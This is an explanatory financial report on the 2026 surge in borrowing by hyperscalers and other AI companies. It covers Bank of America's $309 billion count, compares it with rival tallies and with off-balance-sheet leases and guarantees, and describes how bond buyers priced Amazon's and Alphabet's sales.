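# Bank of America's count of AI bonds in 2026, and how the debt can hurt shareholders

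## Bonds, shares and why rich technology companies borrow for AI

Artificial intelligence runs in data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips. Until 2024 the big technology companies paid for most of theirs with cash from their existing businesses. Since then they have turned to investors, mainly by selling bonds. By August 2026, Bank of America Global Research had counted $309 billion of investment-grade debt raised for AI that year. An article in the Indian business newspaper Mint used the count to argue that this debt can hurt shareholders as well as lenders. To judge that argument, readers need to know what lenders and shareholders each own, and why such rich companies borrow.

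Five of them do most of the building: Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta (the parent of Facebook), Microsoft and Oracle. The industry calls them hyperscalers because they run the largest cloud data centers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the five owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### What a lender owns and what a shareholder owns

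A bond is a loan split into pieces that investors can trade. The buyer lends money, collects fixed interest (the coupon) and gets the original sum back on a set date (the maturity). On October 29, 2026, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in ten parts, as Atkins reported in *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (2026). One part pays 5.55% a year for ten years.

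That 5.55% never changes, but the price at which investors trade the bond does. The two are tied together by the yield, the annual return a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding the bond to maturity:

$$P = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{C}{(1+y)^t} + \frac{F}{(1+y)^T}$$

Here *P* is the price, *C* the yearly interest, *F* the sum the company repays at the end, *T* the number of years and *y* the yield. Suppose that soon after the sale investors can get 6.55% on equally safe ten-year bonds. Nobody will then pay $100 for a bond with a 5.55% coupon, so its price must fall to about $92.80 to yield 6.55%. The same one-point rise would take Microsoft's new 30-year bond, which has a 6.25% coupon, from $100 to about $87.90, a larger fall because its buyer would receive the old coupon for 30 years. (Both prices assume one interest payment a year.) These losses can happen even if nothing goes wrong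 at Microsoft. Someone who holds a bond to maturity still receives every promised dollar, but could have earned more elsewhere in the meantime.

The yield on a company's bond has two parts. The first is the yield on a US Treasury bond of similar maturity, which investors treat as free of default risk. The rest is the spread, which compensates the buyer for the chance that the company defaults and for other drawbacks, such as a glut of similar bonds. Traders measure the spread in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Microsoft's ten-year bond had a spread of 65 basis points, so the Treasury yield at the time made up about 4.9 percentage points of its 5.55% yield. A company's yield can therefore rise because borrowing has become more expensive for everyone or because investors have become more wary of that company.

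Three rating agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, grade how likely a borrower is to pay its debts. Ratings from AAA down to BBB- at S&P (Aaa to Baa3 at Moody's) are investment grade, and anything lower is high-yield, or "junk". Many insurers and bond funds have rules that require them to hold mostly or only investment-grade bonds.

A share is part ownership of a company, and its holder is not promised any payment. Lenders are paid first, and shareholders keep what is left. Suppose a company owes $60 million and owns only a data center. If the building sells for $100 million, the lenders get $60 million and the shareholders get $40 million. If it sells for $300 million, the lenders still get $60 million and the shareholders get $240 million. If it sells for $50 million, the lenders get all of it, which is a sixth less than they are owed, and the shareholders get nothing.

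### Ways to pay for a data center

The simplest source of money is operating cash, which is what customers pay minus the costs of running the business. A company can spend it without the agreement of outside investors, but shareholders give up the dividends or buybacks that the same dollars could have funded. In a buyback, a company purchases its own shares, so the profit is divided among fewer of them. The five hyperscalers spent $13.6 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, down from $81.8 billion a year earlier, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). That reduction left about $68 billion for other uses.

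The next option is investment-grade bonds, which all five can sell. Most are backed by the whole company's promise to repay, with no particular building pledged as security. A well-known borrower can raise tens of billions in a day.

Companies rated below investment grade sell high-yield bonds. In *How the new AI economy is reshaping global credit markets*, a paper for the fund manager T. Rowe Price, Stodden and Dignacco (2026) list data center developers, equipment suppliers, power contractors and young AI infrastructure firms as likely sellers. The hyperscalers have no reason to pay high-yield rates while they keep their investment-grade ratings, but they still have a stake in this market because the developers who borrow in it often build for them.

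A convertible bond pays interest like any other, but its holder can swap it for a fixed number of shares. Investors accept a lower interest rate in return for that option. The option is most valuable when the share price swings widely, so convertibles suit fast-growing companies that would have to pay high interest on ordinary debt. If the shares rise enough, the holders convert, and existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company.

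Selling new shares outright has that effect at once, but the company never has to pay the money back. Ehsan reports that Alphabet, long a heavy buyer of its own shares, has bought none in 2026 and has raised about $12.4 billion by selling them. Phillips noted in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (2026) that Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening the control of its founder, Mark Zuckerberg.

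The last route is private credit, in which a company negotiates loans directly with investment funds and insurers instead of selling debt on public markets, where many investors can buy it. In the best-known case, a joint venture between Meta and the private lender Blue Owl borrowed $27 billion to pay for a Meta data center in Louisiana. Eufinger and Sakasai (2026), in *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk*, put the total of such off-balance-sheet financing, which a company does not record as its own debt, at roughly $65 billion by the spring of 2026. S&P still adds obligations that behave like debt to its own measure of what a hyperscaler owes, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*.

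According to a table by Stodden and Dignacco, hyperscalers can use investment-grade bonds, private credit and securities backed by the income of finished data centers, while lower-rated companies can use high-yield bonds and loans. This division is accurate for the public bond markets but too simple for private credit, since private funds have lent to companies below investment grade for decades.

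### How spending overtook cash flow

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex, and a company can pay it out, save it or use it to repay debt. For most of their history, the hyperscalers had large free cash flow.

At the start of 2025, analysts expected the five to spend $296 billion in 2026. By February 2026 the forecast was over $580 billion, and by mid-May it was over $690 billion. In June, Goldman Sachs analysts put the consensus at $770 billion, equal to 100% of operating cash flow, in a note quoted by Axios in *AI debt boom ramps up with Nvidia bond sale* (2026).

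The third-quarter results took the group past that mark. Ehsan found that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $542.9 billion from operations. That left a deficit of $14 billion, compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier. Capex had never before exceeded operating cash flow in data that go back to 2011. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the 2026 spending plans of four of the companies, excluding Oracle, and gets $720–740 billion. Those four had spent a little over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves more than $200 billion for the last quarter. The June estimate now looks about right, or slightly low.

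| Company | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 | Planned capex, 2026 | S&P rating | Moody's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion | AAA | Aaa |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion | AA+ | Aa2 |
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion | AA | A1 |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion | AA- | Aa3 |
| Oracle | — | — | BBB- | Baa2 |

The cash flow figures come from 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, and the plans come from Fitzgerald. Atkins gives Microsoft's ratings as of October, and GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers* gives the other companies' ratings as of July. Oracle has a different financial calendar and did not report in the October round, but it was already the most financially stretched of the five in May, when Eufinger and Sakasai put its projected 2026 capex at about twice its operating cash flow.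 They still expected Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow to stay narrowly positive for the year.

These deficits come from heavy investment, not failing businesses. Amazon (2026) reported that its operating cash flow rose 29% to $168.3 billion in the twelve months to September, but its free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion because purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion. It made a profit of $20.7 billion in the third quarter. A company can be profitable while its free cash flow is negative because it pays for a chip at once but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts.

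Figures for a single quarter are also noisy. Alphabet's outflow included a $5.2 billion fine paid to the European Union and a build-up of chips for sale to customers. Microsoft's capex for the quarter was $39.4 billion in cash, or $45.2 billion including finance leases, under which it gets equipment or buildings now and pays in installments. Its positive free cash flow is calculated using the smaller figure.

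S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB- on July 9, 2026 and tied the decision to the scale of the company's AI spending, according to PPC Land (2026). A further one-notch cut would put Oracle in junk territory at S&P, though Moody's rated it one notch higher. The other four companies are rated well above junk.

### Why they borrow

The five companies borrowed far more than they needed to cover their cash shortfall. Their deficit was $14 billion, or about $65 billion after including the $50.6 billion they paid out in dividends and buybacks over the same nine months. Atkins counts $182 billion of hyperscaler bonds sold in the US market by the end of October, or $157 billion without Microsoft's late sale. Some of that money replaced old debt, and a good part of the rest must have gone into other investments or been held as cash. Alphabet, for example, was $9 billion short in the third quarter but raised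 about $41 billion from bonds and shares.

Amanda Lynam, who leads credit strategy research at Goldman Sachs, explained this in a podcast that Goldman Sachs (2026) recorded in August. She said the companies are raising money early for an investment program that will last years, using each source of capital in turn while it is available. They also have to pay for an investment before it brings in revenue, which the hyperscalers themselves say takes between three months and two years. Lynam expected debt to pay for about a third of their capex in 2026, up from 27% in 2025, and for 35% in 2027, which Goldman expects to be the peak.

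Another reason is that a company with very little debt and a double-A rating can borrow a lot more and still count as a safe credit. Lynam thinks some managers are asking whether they need to be rated so highly. Drug makers and telecom companies went through the same change in earlier years, often to pay for acquisitions. Debt that costs slightly more than before is still worth taking on if the data centers earn what the companies expect. The argument depends mostly on those expected returns, which are the companies' own estimates. Goldman also has a commercial interest here, since it runs a desk that sells bonds to investors, and the head of that desk was the other guest on the podcast.

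Microsoft borrowed $25 billion even though it did not need the money. Its operating cash flow covered its capex, and it expects positive free cash flow through June 2027. The day before the sale, its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that Microsoft would seek outside funding "when we believe it is attractive to do so", and spoke of preserving cash flow and flexibility, as Azhar reported in *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (2026). This fits Lynam's account better than the idea that companies are running out of cash. Meta's case also fits Lynam's account better, since it had more than $82 billion in cash and securities when it reported its negative quarter.

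The other companies may have less choice about borrowing. S&P Global Ratings, in *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), expects negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 across six companies, the five hyperscalers and SpaceX. If that lasts, companies that now borrow before they need the money could end up having to borrow.

Lynam's team estimated in two ways how much more the hyperscalers could borrow. The first was based on their earnings. If they raised their total debt to three times yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, or their debt minus cash to twice those earnings, they could borrow about $2 trillion more and, in Goldman's judgment, remain investment grade. The second was based on how much investors would buy. The three largest borrowers in the US investment-grade market are banks, and none has more than $175 billion of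 bonds in the main index. Bringing each hyperscaler up to that size would add only $510 billion. Some of Goldman's clients thought even that was too high, because they already own so many technology shares. Lynam regards the smaller number as the real limit, and expects private lenders and bond markets outside the United States to supply much of any borrowing above it.

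## What Bank of America counted, and how other counts compare

The Mint report has the same wording as Dow Jones' *The AI Bond Bonanza Could be a Big Problem* (August 20, 2026), which cites three figures from Bank of America Global Research. Companies had raised $456 billion for AI from public markets so far in 2026, including $309 billion of investment-grade debt. They had issued $136 billion of such debt in all of 2025.

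The 2026 figure is 2.3 times the 2025 figure. Investment-grade bonds supplied 68% of the money, and the remaining $147 billion came from other parts of the public markets.

The comparison with 2025 sets less than eight months against twelve. If companies had kept borrowing at the same daily pace, $309 billion by August 20 would have become about $486 billion by the end of December, or 3.6 times the 2025 total. But big companies sell bonds in bursts, and in 2025 the burst came late. Webull (2026), a brokerage relaying a Bloomberg count, reported that six technology companies had sold about $182 billion of investment-grade dollar bonds by mid-July 2026, compared with less than $13 billion in the same months of 2025. That fourteenfold rise is a poor guide to full-year growth because most of the 2025 sales came after mid-July. Bank of America's ratio of 2.3 is more useful because it sets a minimum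 for full-year growth, since the 2026 total can only go up.

### What counts as AI debt

Dow Jones gives the totals without explaining how Bank of America calculated them, and Prior (2026) repeated them a day later in *AI Debt Surge Threatens To Crowd Out Stock Market*, also without a method. Neither explains which borrowers and currencies the bank included, whether it subtracted repayments, or how it counted bonds that companies sell for general purposes. Other published figures narrow down some of the answers.

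Dow Jones names six issuers, the five hyperscalers and Nvidia, but known sales suggest a longer list. According to Interactive Brokers, Nvidia and SpaceX each sold $25 billion of high-grade bonds in June. Bloomberg's July count includes both, so the other four companies in it (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) had sold about $132 billion. By late October, just before Microsoft's $25 billion sale, Atkins's count of hyperscaler bonds in the US market was $157 billion. The hyperscalers' total in August must have been between those two numbers. Adding Nvidia and SpaceX's $50 billion gives $182–207 billion, still more than $100 billion short of $309 billion.

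Bonds in other currencies could account for a third to a half of that gap. RTTNews' *Bank Of America Boosts Hyperscaler Bond Issuance Forecast* (2026) reports that the bank expected about a quarter of the hyperscalers' issuance to be in foreign currencies. If that share held, and if the August count covers all currencies, roughly $50–83 billion came from other borrowers. Chipmakers such as Broadcom, power companies and data center projects are the obvious candidates. The estimate is rough, but the count must include some borrowers besides the hyperscalers.

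The verbs "raised" and "issued" in the Dow Jones article suggest a gross count, which includes all new bonds without subtracting old ones repaid. If a company repays $10 billion of bonds and sells $10 billion of new ones, the gross count rises by $10 billion even though the company's debt hasn't changed. The net figure matters more to shareholders, because only additional debt adds to the claims ahead of theirs.

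Bonds sold for general purposes are harder to count as AI debt, because a large company rarely promises to spend the proceeds on one thing and money is interchangeable. If Alphabet sells a bond and builds a data center with operating cash, the bond may be paying for something else that the cash would have covered. Anyone counting AI debt must either include every bond from a company that invests heavily in AI or guess what share to include.

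Bank of America seems to have counted all of the hyperscalers' borrowing, whatever its purpose. In November 2025 it counted $121 billion of borrowing by the five hyperscalers alone, according to *Big 5 AI ‘hyperscalers’ have quadrupled their use of debt* (Edwards, 2025). Its figure for all AI-related investment-grade debt in that year is only $15 billion higher. Unless the bank changed its definitions in between, it probably deducted little for borrowing unrelated to AI.

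The "AI bond" label can cover more than debt for data centers. In early 2026, Amazon sold $54 billion of bonds in several currencies, which RTTNews links to Amazon's investment in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Bank of America had left the sale out of its earlier forecast for hyperscaler bonds and raised the forecast by 25% afterwards. If the August count also includes the sale, about a sixth of the $309 billion went toward a stake in OpenAI rather than data centers owned by Amazon, though OpenAI may well spend the money on computing.

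The $309 billion is best read as gross investment-grade borrowing by companies closely involved in AI. The share of it spent on AI equipment is unknown.

### The other $147 billion

Dow Jones does not break down the $147 billion, which could consist of high-yield bonds, convertibles, securities backed by rents or loans, and shares. The mix matters because companies never have to repay the money they raise from shares.

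The $456 billion may include shares as well as debt. Dow Jones cites the figures as evidence that companies are "primarily" using debt markets, and "primarily" would be an odd word if the whole amount were debt. Prior also read the figures as a contrast between bonds and shares.

Alphabet had announced an $80 billion stock sale by June 3, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). SpaceX planned to raise about $75 billion in its initial public offering. Together these sales come to about $155 billion, which is more than the remainder, so Bank of America cannot have counted both in full.

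卜 (2026), in *美银Hartnett：AI与ABB的矛盾正在引爆，科技股真正的解压窗口要等到明年*, reported that Bank of America's investment strategists later put the hyperscalers' share sales in 2026 at $89 billion, in the October 29 issue of a weekly note. Yet Ehsan found that Alphabet, the one hyperscaler known to be selling shares on a large scale, had raised about $12.4 billion that way. Perhaps the strategists counted the sales Alphabet had announced, while Ehsan counted the cash it had received. If the August figure followed the strategists' approach and included a similar sum, about $58 billion would be left for high-yield bonds, convertibles and everything else.

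But EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), published on November 28, gives estimates of $368 billion for investment-grade AI bonds and $599 billion for AI-related debt, which appear to be updates of the same two figures. EconoTimes doesn't say who made either estimate. If they do continue Bank of America's series, the $456 billion in August also covered all AI-related debt.

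Judging by the wording of the Dow Jones article, the $456 billion probably includes some share sales, counted at less than their announced size, so only the $309 billion is safe to treat as debt.

### Bank of America's interest in the market

Bank of America also earns fees by arranging sales of bonds in its count. Dan Mead, who runs the bank's desk for placing new investment-grade bonds with investors, told Bloomberg that the market had shown it could absorb large deals, according to Webull. Matt McQueen, who oversees the bank's global credit business, described the search for funding in Yahoo! Finance Canada's *The $3 Trillion AI Data Center Build-Out Becomes All-Consuming For Debt Markets*: "You have to turn over all avenues to make this work."

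Bank of America also lends, and has pledged $250 billion for infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found close to $1 trillion of AI-related exposure at the largest US bank holding companies. That sum covers large technology firms, data center developers, private credit funds, utilities, and companies that exist only to hold a single project. The Fed does not publish figures for each bank, but Bank of America is the second-largest in the country, so it presumably holds a good part of the total.

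None of this gives much reason to distrust the $309 billion, because most large bond sales are public and a rival could add them up and spot an inflated total. There is more room for bias in deciding which bonds count as AI and in the advice that accompanies the numbers. In the October note, the strategists called investment-grade technology bonds "diamonds in the rough", meaning neglected bargains, while colleagues elsewhere in the bank were earning fees from selling such bonds.

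The bank's forecasts have been too low, although one would expect a seller to forecast too high. Around March 2026, it predicted that hyperscalers would sell $175 billion of bonds in the whole year, of which they had already sold $110 billion. It expected another $20 billion from Microsoft and $15 billion from Alphabet. Microsoft sold $25 billion in one day in October, and Alphabet raised $29 billion in a single month.

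### Why the rival counts differ

The Alphabet figure comes from Free Press Journal (2026), which reported on a note by Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies. Wood counted $223 billion of hyperscaler bonds in 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Bank of America's strategists had counted $182 billion as of October 29.

Currency probably explains most of that difference. The strategists' $182 billion equals Atkins's total for the US market, which suggests it leaves out bonds sold abroad. If dollar bonds were three quarters of the hyperscalers' borrowing, as Bank of America forecast, the worldwide total would be about $243 billion. That is close to Wood's number and within the $228–296 billion range that EconoTimes quotes for the five companies, again without naming an author.

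Bloomberg's July count came to $182 billion, the same as the October count, but it includes $50 billion from Nvidia and SpaceX, which are not hyperscalers. The hyperscalers sold roughly $50 billion more in dollar bonds between the two dates, half of it in Microsoft's sale.

Some of the published figures are forecasts for the full year. Kitco's *Banks get creative and look further afield as AI-fueled debt soars* (2026) reported in late June that the hyperscalers had already sold more investment-grade bonds than in all of 2025, and were on course for the $250 billion that BNP Paribas predicted. Morgan Stanley's forecast, reported by Interactive Brokers, was much larger, at nearly $570 billion, because it covered all kinds of AI-related borrowing worldwide.

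Other tallies fall between the narrowest and the widest. Goldman Sachs counted $194 billion, S&P Global $255 billion in June, and Bloomberg over $300 billion by October.

The Federal Reserve's measure is the largest. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that the Fed's November *Financial Stability Report* put debt issuance tied to "advanced computing" at more than $680 billion by October, about five times the $130 billion of 2023. The Fed used a broader definition than Bank of America did for its $309 billion. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网*, notes that the debt now includes structured credit (securities backed by pools of loans or rents) and project finance, in which lenders rely on the income of one project.

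The Fed also counted some sales that are legally private. According to EconoTimes, its measure includes public deals and securities sold under Rule 144A but excludes placements under Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act. Rule 144A lets large institutions buy and trade bonds that the borrower has not registered with the US securities regulator. Most high-yield bonds are sold this way, so the Fed's count includes many of the smaller AI companies. In a Section 4(a)(2) placement, the borrower negotiates directly with a few buyers. Some of the largest AI deals take that form, so even the $680 billion is incomplete.

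The Fed's figures and the $368 billion estimate appear roughly consistent on investment-grade debt. According to the Fed, advanced computing made up about 31% of the investment-grade bonds that nonfinancial companies issued in 2026. If that share was $368 billion, those companies issued about $1.2 trillion in total. That is plausible, since Kitco reported that bankers thought the whole investment-grade market, including banks, might exceed $2 trillion that year for the first time. If the two do agree, the other $300 billion or so in the Fed's measure is high-yield debt, structured credit and project finance.

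The $599 billion estimate is harder to compare with the other figures. EconoTimes warns that it is not a subset of the Fed's figure, because the definitions differ. The same article gives a range of $570–680 billion for broad measures that include high-yield bonds. The lower end matches Morgan Stanley's June forecast and the upper end matches the Fed's count, so the range may combine a forecast with an actual count.

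| Count | Date (2026) | Borrowers | What it includes | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America forecast | About March | Hyperscalers | Investment-grade bonds, full year | $175 billion | RTTNews |
| BNP Paribas forecast | June | Hyperscalers | Investment-grade bonds, full year | $250 billion | Kitco |
| Morgan Stanley forecast | June | AI-related, worldwide | All borrowing, full year | Nearly $570 billion | Interactive Brokers |
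| Bloomberg | By mid-July | Four hyperscalers, Nvidia, SpaceX | Investment-grade dollar bonds | $182 billion | Webull |
| Bank of America | August 20 | AI-related | Investment-grade debt | $309 billion | Dow Jones |
| Jefferies | During 2026 | Hyperscalers | Bonds | $223 billion | Free Press Journal |
| Bank of America strategists | October 29 | Hyperscalers | Debt, probably in dollars | $182 billion | 卜 |
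| Federal Reserve | October | Advanced computing | Public and Rule 144A debt | Over $680 billion | Lichtenberg |
| No named author | November | AI-related | Investment-grade bonds | $368 billion | EconoTimes |
| No named author | November | AI-related | All debt | $599 billion | EconoTimes |

The counts also differ for 2025. Wood's figure was $108 billion for the hyperscalers, and Bank of America's was $136 billion for AI-related investment-grade debt. Yahoo! Finance Canada reported at least $200 billion for AI companies and projects, and said this was probably an undercount because many deals are private.

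The counts differ much less on growth. Wood's figure for 2026 is 2.1 times the one for 2025, Bank of America's is 2.3 times, and Morgan Stanley expected its broad measure to more than double. Any of these counts can support an argument about how fast AI borrowing is rising, but an argument that depends on the amount needs to specify whose debt is included.

The Fed also estimated that outstanding public debt tied to advanced computing totaled more than $1.1 trillion in October. If that covers roughly the same securities as the $680 billion, about three fifths of the debt was less than a year old. Little of it can have come due yet, so the gap between gross and net issuance of AI debt is probably still small. This reasoning doesn't apply to the bonds hyperscalers issued before the boom.

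### Meta's Hyperion and debt outside the company

A count of a company's bonds leaves out debt that others take on backed by its promises, as in Meta's joint venture with Blue Owl in Louisiana. Ren (2025) reported in *An AI Bubble?* that Meta completed the $27 billion financing package for the data center there, Hyperion, in late October 2025.

The joint venture borrows the $27 billion and owns the campus. Meta rents the buildings, and the venture uses the rent to pay its lenders. If Meta had sold $27 billion of its own bonds instead, its balance sheet would show that much more debt and, once it had spent the money, that much more in buildings.

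Lenders face a further danger, that Meta might leave and the buildings might then be worth little. Meta covers part of that risk with a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the property is worth less than an agreed amount when the lease ends. In general such a guarantee pays

$$\text{payment} = \min\{K,\ \max(0,\ G - V)\}$$

where *G* is the guaranteed value, *V* is what the property is worth and *K* is the most the guarantor can owe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company guarantees a value of $20 billion with a cap of $15 billion. If the buildings are worth $25 billion at the end, it pays nothing. If they are worth $12 billion, it pays $8 billion, and if they are worth $2 billion, it pays the full $15 billion.

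According to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that quotes Meta's filing, the company has recorded no liability for the Louisiana guarantee because it does not consider a payment probable. That is normal accounting, and Meta discloses the guarantee to investors. But a data center would most likely lose its value in a slump in demand for AI, so the bill would hit shareholders when Meta's own business was probably under strain too.

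Counts of AI debt treat this deal differently. On November 11, 2025, Ren put the five hyperscalers' bond sales at $93 billion. About a week later, Bank of America reported $121 billion, which Edwards notes includes the $27 billion for Hyperion. The companies may have sold some new bonds in between, but the joint venture could account for almost all of the $28 billion difference. So, at least in 2025, Bank of America attributed to Meta a debt that Meta does not record as its own. It is unknown whether the $309 billion includes similar deals, but they could plausibly be part of the $50–83 billion that the big companies' bonds don't account for.

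### Leases, contracts and guarantees

Hyperion is a small part of what bond counts leave out. The Fed examined seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. By the middle of 2026, they had more than $1 trillion of signed leases that had not yet started, and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments. Lichtenberg reports that none of the Fed's five previous stability reports had a section on data center financing.

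These promises stay off the balance sheet for different reasons. A company records a lease as a liability when it can start using the building, so a lease on a data center still under construction does not yet appear. It records the cost of chips or electricity when the supplier delivers them, even if a "take-or-pay" contract obliges it to pay for goods it no longer wants. A guarantee usually appears in full only if the company thinks it will have to pay.

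The Fed published totals without a breakdown by company. Cape Fear Advisors recalculated them from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion, slightly more than the roughly $3.07 trillion it read off the Fed's chart.

| Type of commitment | Total, mid-2026 | Largest known parts |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707 billion; Nvidia, $279 billion |
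| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51 billion; Broadcom, $29 billion; Meta, $28 billion |

Most of the $3 trillion is what the seven companies have agreed to pay for their own buildings, chips and power. Guarantees of other companies' obligations make up about 4%, but that share is growing fast. On August 17 Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion at an Ohio data center campus that the energy company SB Energy is developing and where OpenAI will pay rent. Nvidia would have to pay if the tenant became insolvent or missed payments and didn't make them up. The cap on the guarantee declines over 20 years. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that this contract nearly doubles the seven companies' guarantees, to $220 billion, or about 7% of the total.

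Adding the $3 trillion to the $309 billion would be misleading. The Fed warns that the commitments are "not directly comparable" with debt, partly because the Fed adds up future payments at face value. A lease that costs $1 billion a year for 20 years counts as $20 billion, although at a discount rate of 6% those payments are worth about $11.5 billion today. Companies also get the use of a building or a delivery of chips for most of the money, whereas interest on an old bond buys nothing new. The sum would also count some dollars twice. If Alphabet signs a contract for equipment this year and sells a bond next year to pay for it, the same purchase appears first as a commitment and then as debt.

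The total also includes sums that the companies may never pay. Nvidia and Alphabet usually have to pay on a guarantee only if another company fails. The total also counts both the rent and the guarantee on Meta's Louisiana campus at their maximum, although they are for the same buildings.

Still, the commitments limit what managers can do if demand disappoints. A company that has signed a 20-year lease can't just stop, as it could if it were building with its own cash. It must pay, sublet or negotiate a way out. The developer has borrowed against that lease, so the big company's promise to pay rent secures a weaker company's debt. Chipmakers similarly support the debt of smaller AI firms by guaranteeing the resale value of chips those firms have pledged to lenders. According to Lichtenberg, high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the resulting debt.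 Fed Governor Michael Barr warned in a speech on November 16 that sell-offs can be worse because investors cannot easily tell where the risk lies.

The Bank of England, the British central bank, did combine debt and commitments, and EconoTimes reports that it put the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. The Fed's figures give a similar total of about $3.9 trillion. That is the sum of $3.07 trillion of commitments and the more than $800 billion of recorded debt that Barr expected the seven companies to have before the end of the year. (EconoTimes reports that their debt had already passed $800 billion by June.) The two totals are less comparable than they look, because the Fed's seven include Nvidia and Broadcom, which supply the hyperscalers. When Microsoft orders chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia reserves factory capacity to make them, the Fed's total includes both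 commitments.

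## How bond buyers price AI debt

Unlike leases and guarantees, bonds have a market price. Each time a hyperscaler sells new bonds, investors decide how much extra yield they want over Treasuries, and that extra yield rose a good deal between the summer of 2025 and the autumn of 2026. The effect on shareholders depends on the reason. If buyers simply own too many bonds from the same few companies, those companies pay somewhat more interest. If buyers doubt that AI spending will pay off, they also doubt the profits that shareholders are counting on.

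### Amazon's $25 billion sale, step by step

Large bond sales usually take a single day. On July 7, 2026, Amazon's banks offered investors bonds in eight parts, with maturities from three to 40 years. For each part, the banks named a spread over Treasuries, called the initial price talk. Banks start high to attract orders. The spread on the 40-year bond must have started at about 1.45 percentage points, since Transport Topics' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale* (2026) reports a later cut of 0.2 points to about 1.25.

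Fund managers and insurers then sent in orders, which the banks collected in an order book that peaked at $62 billion. Orders at this stage aren't binding. Investors often ask for more than they want because they expect to get only part of it, and they can reduce or withdraw an order if the terms change.

With orders at two and a half times the bonds on offer, the banks lowered the spreads, a step called tightening. Investors who had wanted the bonds only on the original terms then withdrew a third of the orders. *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) both put the remaining orders at about $41 billion. That was still 1.6 times the bonds on offer, so Amazon could complete the sale, but it probably couldn't have pushed the spreads much lower.

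The banks then fixed the final spreads and divided the bonds among the buyers. Amazon set each bond's coupon close to its final yield. The spreads below come from *Amazon secures $25 billion for AI buildout as bond demand cools* (2026), an Investing.com report, and the amounts and coupons come from Gibson Dunn (2026), Amazon's law firm. The remaining $750 million had a floating interest rate.

| Maturity | Amount | Coupon | Spread over Treasuries |
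|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $3.5 billion | 4.6% | 40 basis points |
| 5 years | $4.25 billion | 4.8% | 55 basis points |
| 7 years | $3 billion | 5.1% | 70 basis points |
| 10 years | $4.5 billion | 5.3% | 80 basis points |
| 20 years | $2.75 billion | 6.0% | 100 basis points |
| 30 years | $4 billion | 6.1% | 110 basis points |
| 40 years | $2.25 billion | 6.25% | 125 basis points |

Amazon also had to pay more than its existing bonds yielded. Bankers call this extra yield the new-issue concession. Gerut (2026), in *Amazon’s $25 billion ‘surprise’ bond sale dangled extra yield*, reported that Bank of America put it at 18 to 21 basis points on the longest bonds. The median concession in 2026 was 12 basis points, up from 2.25 in 2025, according to data from LSEG, a financial data company, cited by Murugaboopathy (2026).

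People who already owned Amazon's bonds lost money that day, because many investors sold old bonds to pay for new ones. 金融界's *AI融资“轰炸”债市！亚马逊(AMZN.US)250亿美元发债引发科技债抛售* (2026) reports that the spread on an existing Amazon bond due in 2046 rose by 21 basis points to 97, which would have cost its holders a little over 2% of its value. Amazon's new bond due in the same year had a spread of 100, which was 24 basis points above the old bond's spread before the sale but only three above it afterwards. An Alphabet bond due in 2066 also fell as its spread rose 12 basis points, although Alphabet sold no bonds that day.

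Amazon's two previous dollar bond sales had gone better. *Amazon Sells $15 Billion in First U.S. Dollar Bonds in Three Years* (Particle.news) gives the terms of the November 2025 sale, and Treasury & Risk (2026) gives the terms of the March sale. The table also includes Alphabet's August 6 sale, which Dina (2026) reports in *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out*.

| Sale | Size | Orders | Orders per dollar sold | Longest bond | First spread | Final spread |
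|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, November 2025 | $15 billion | $80 billion | 5.3 | 40 years | 1.15 points | 0.85 points |
| Amazon, March 2026 | $37 billion | $126 billion | 3.4 | 50 years | — | 1.30 points |
| Amazon, July 2026 | $25 billion | $62 billion | 2.5 | 40 years | 1.45 points | 1.25 points |
| Alphabet, August 2026 | $25 billion | $115 billion | 4.6 | 40 years | 1.55 points | 1.30 points |

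In eight months, the spread on a new 40-year Amazon bond rose by 0.40 points, while orders per dollar sold fell by half.

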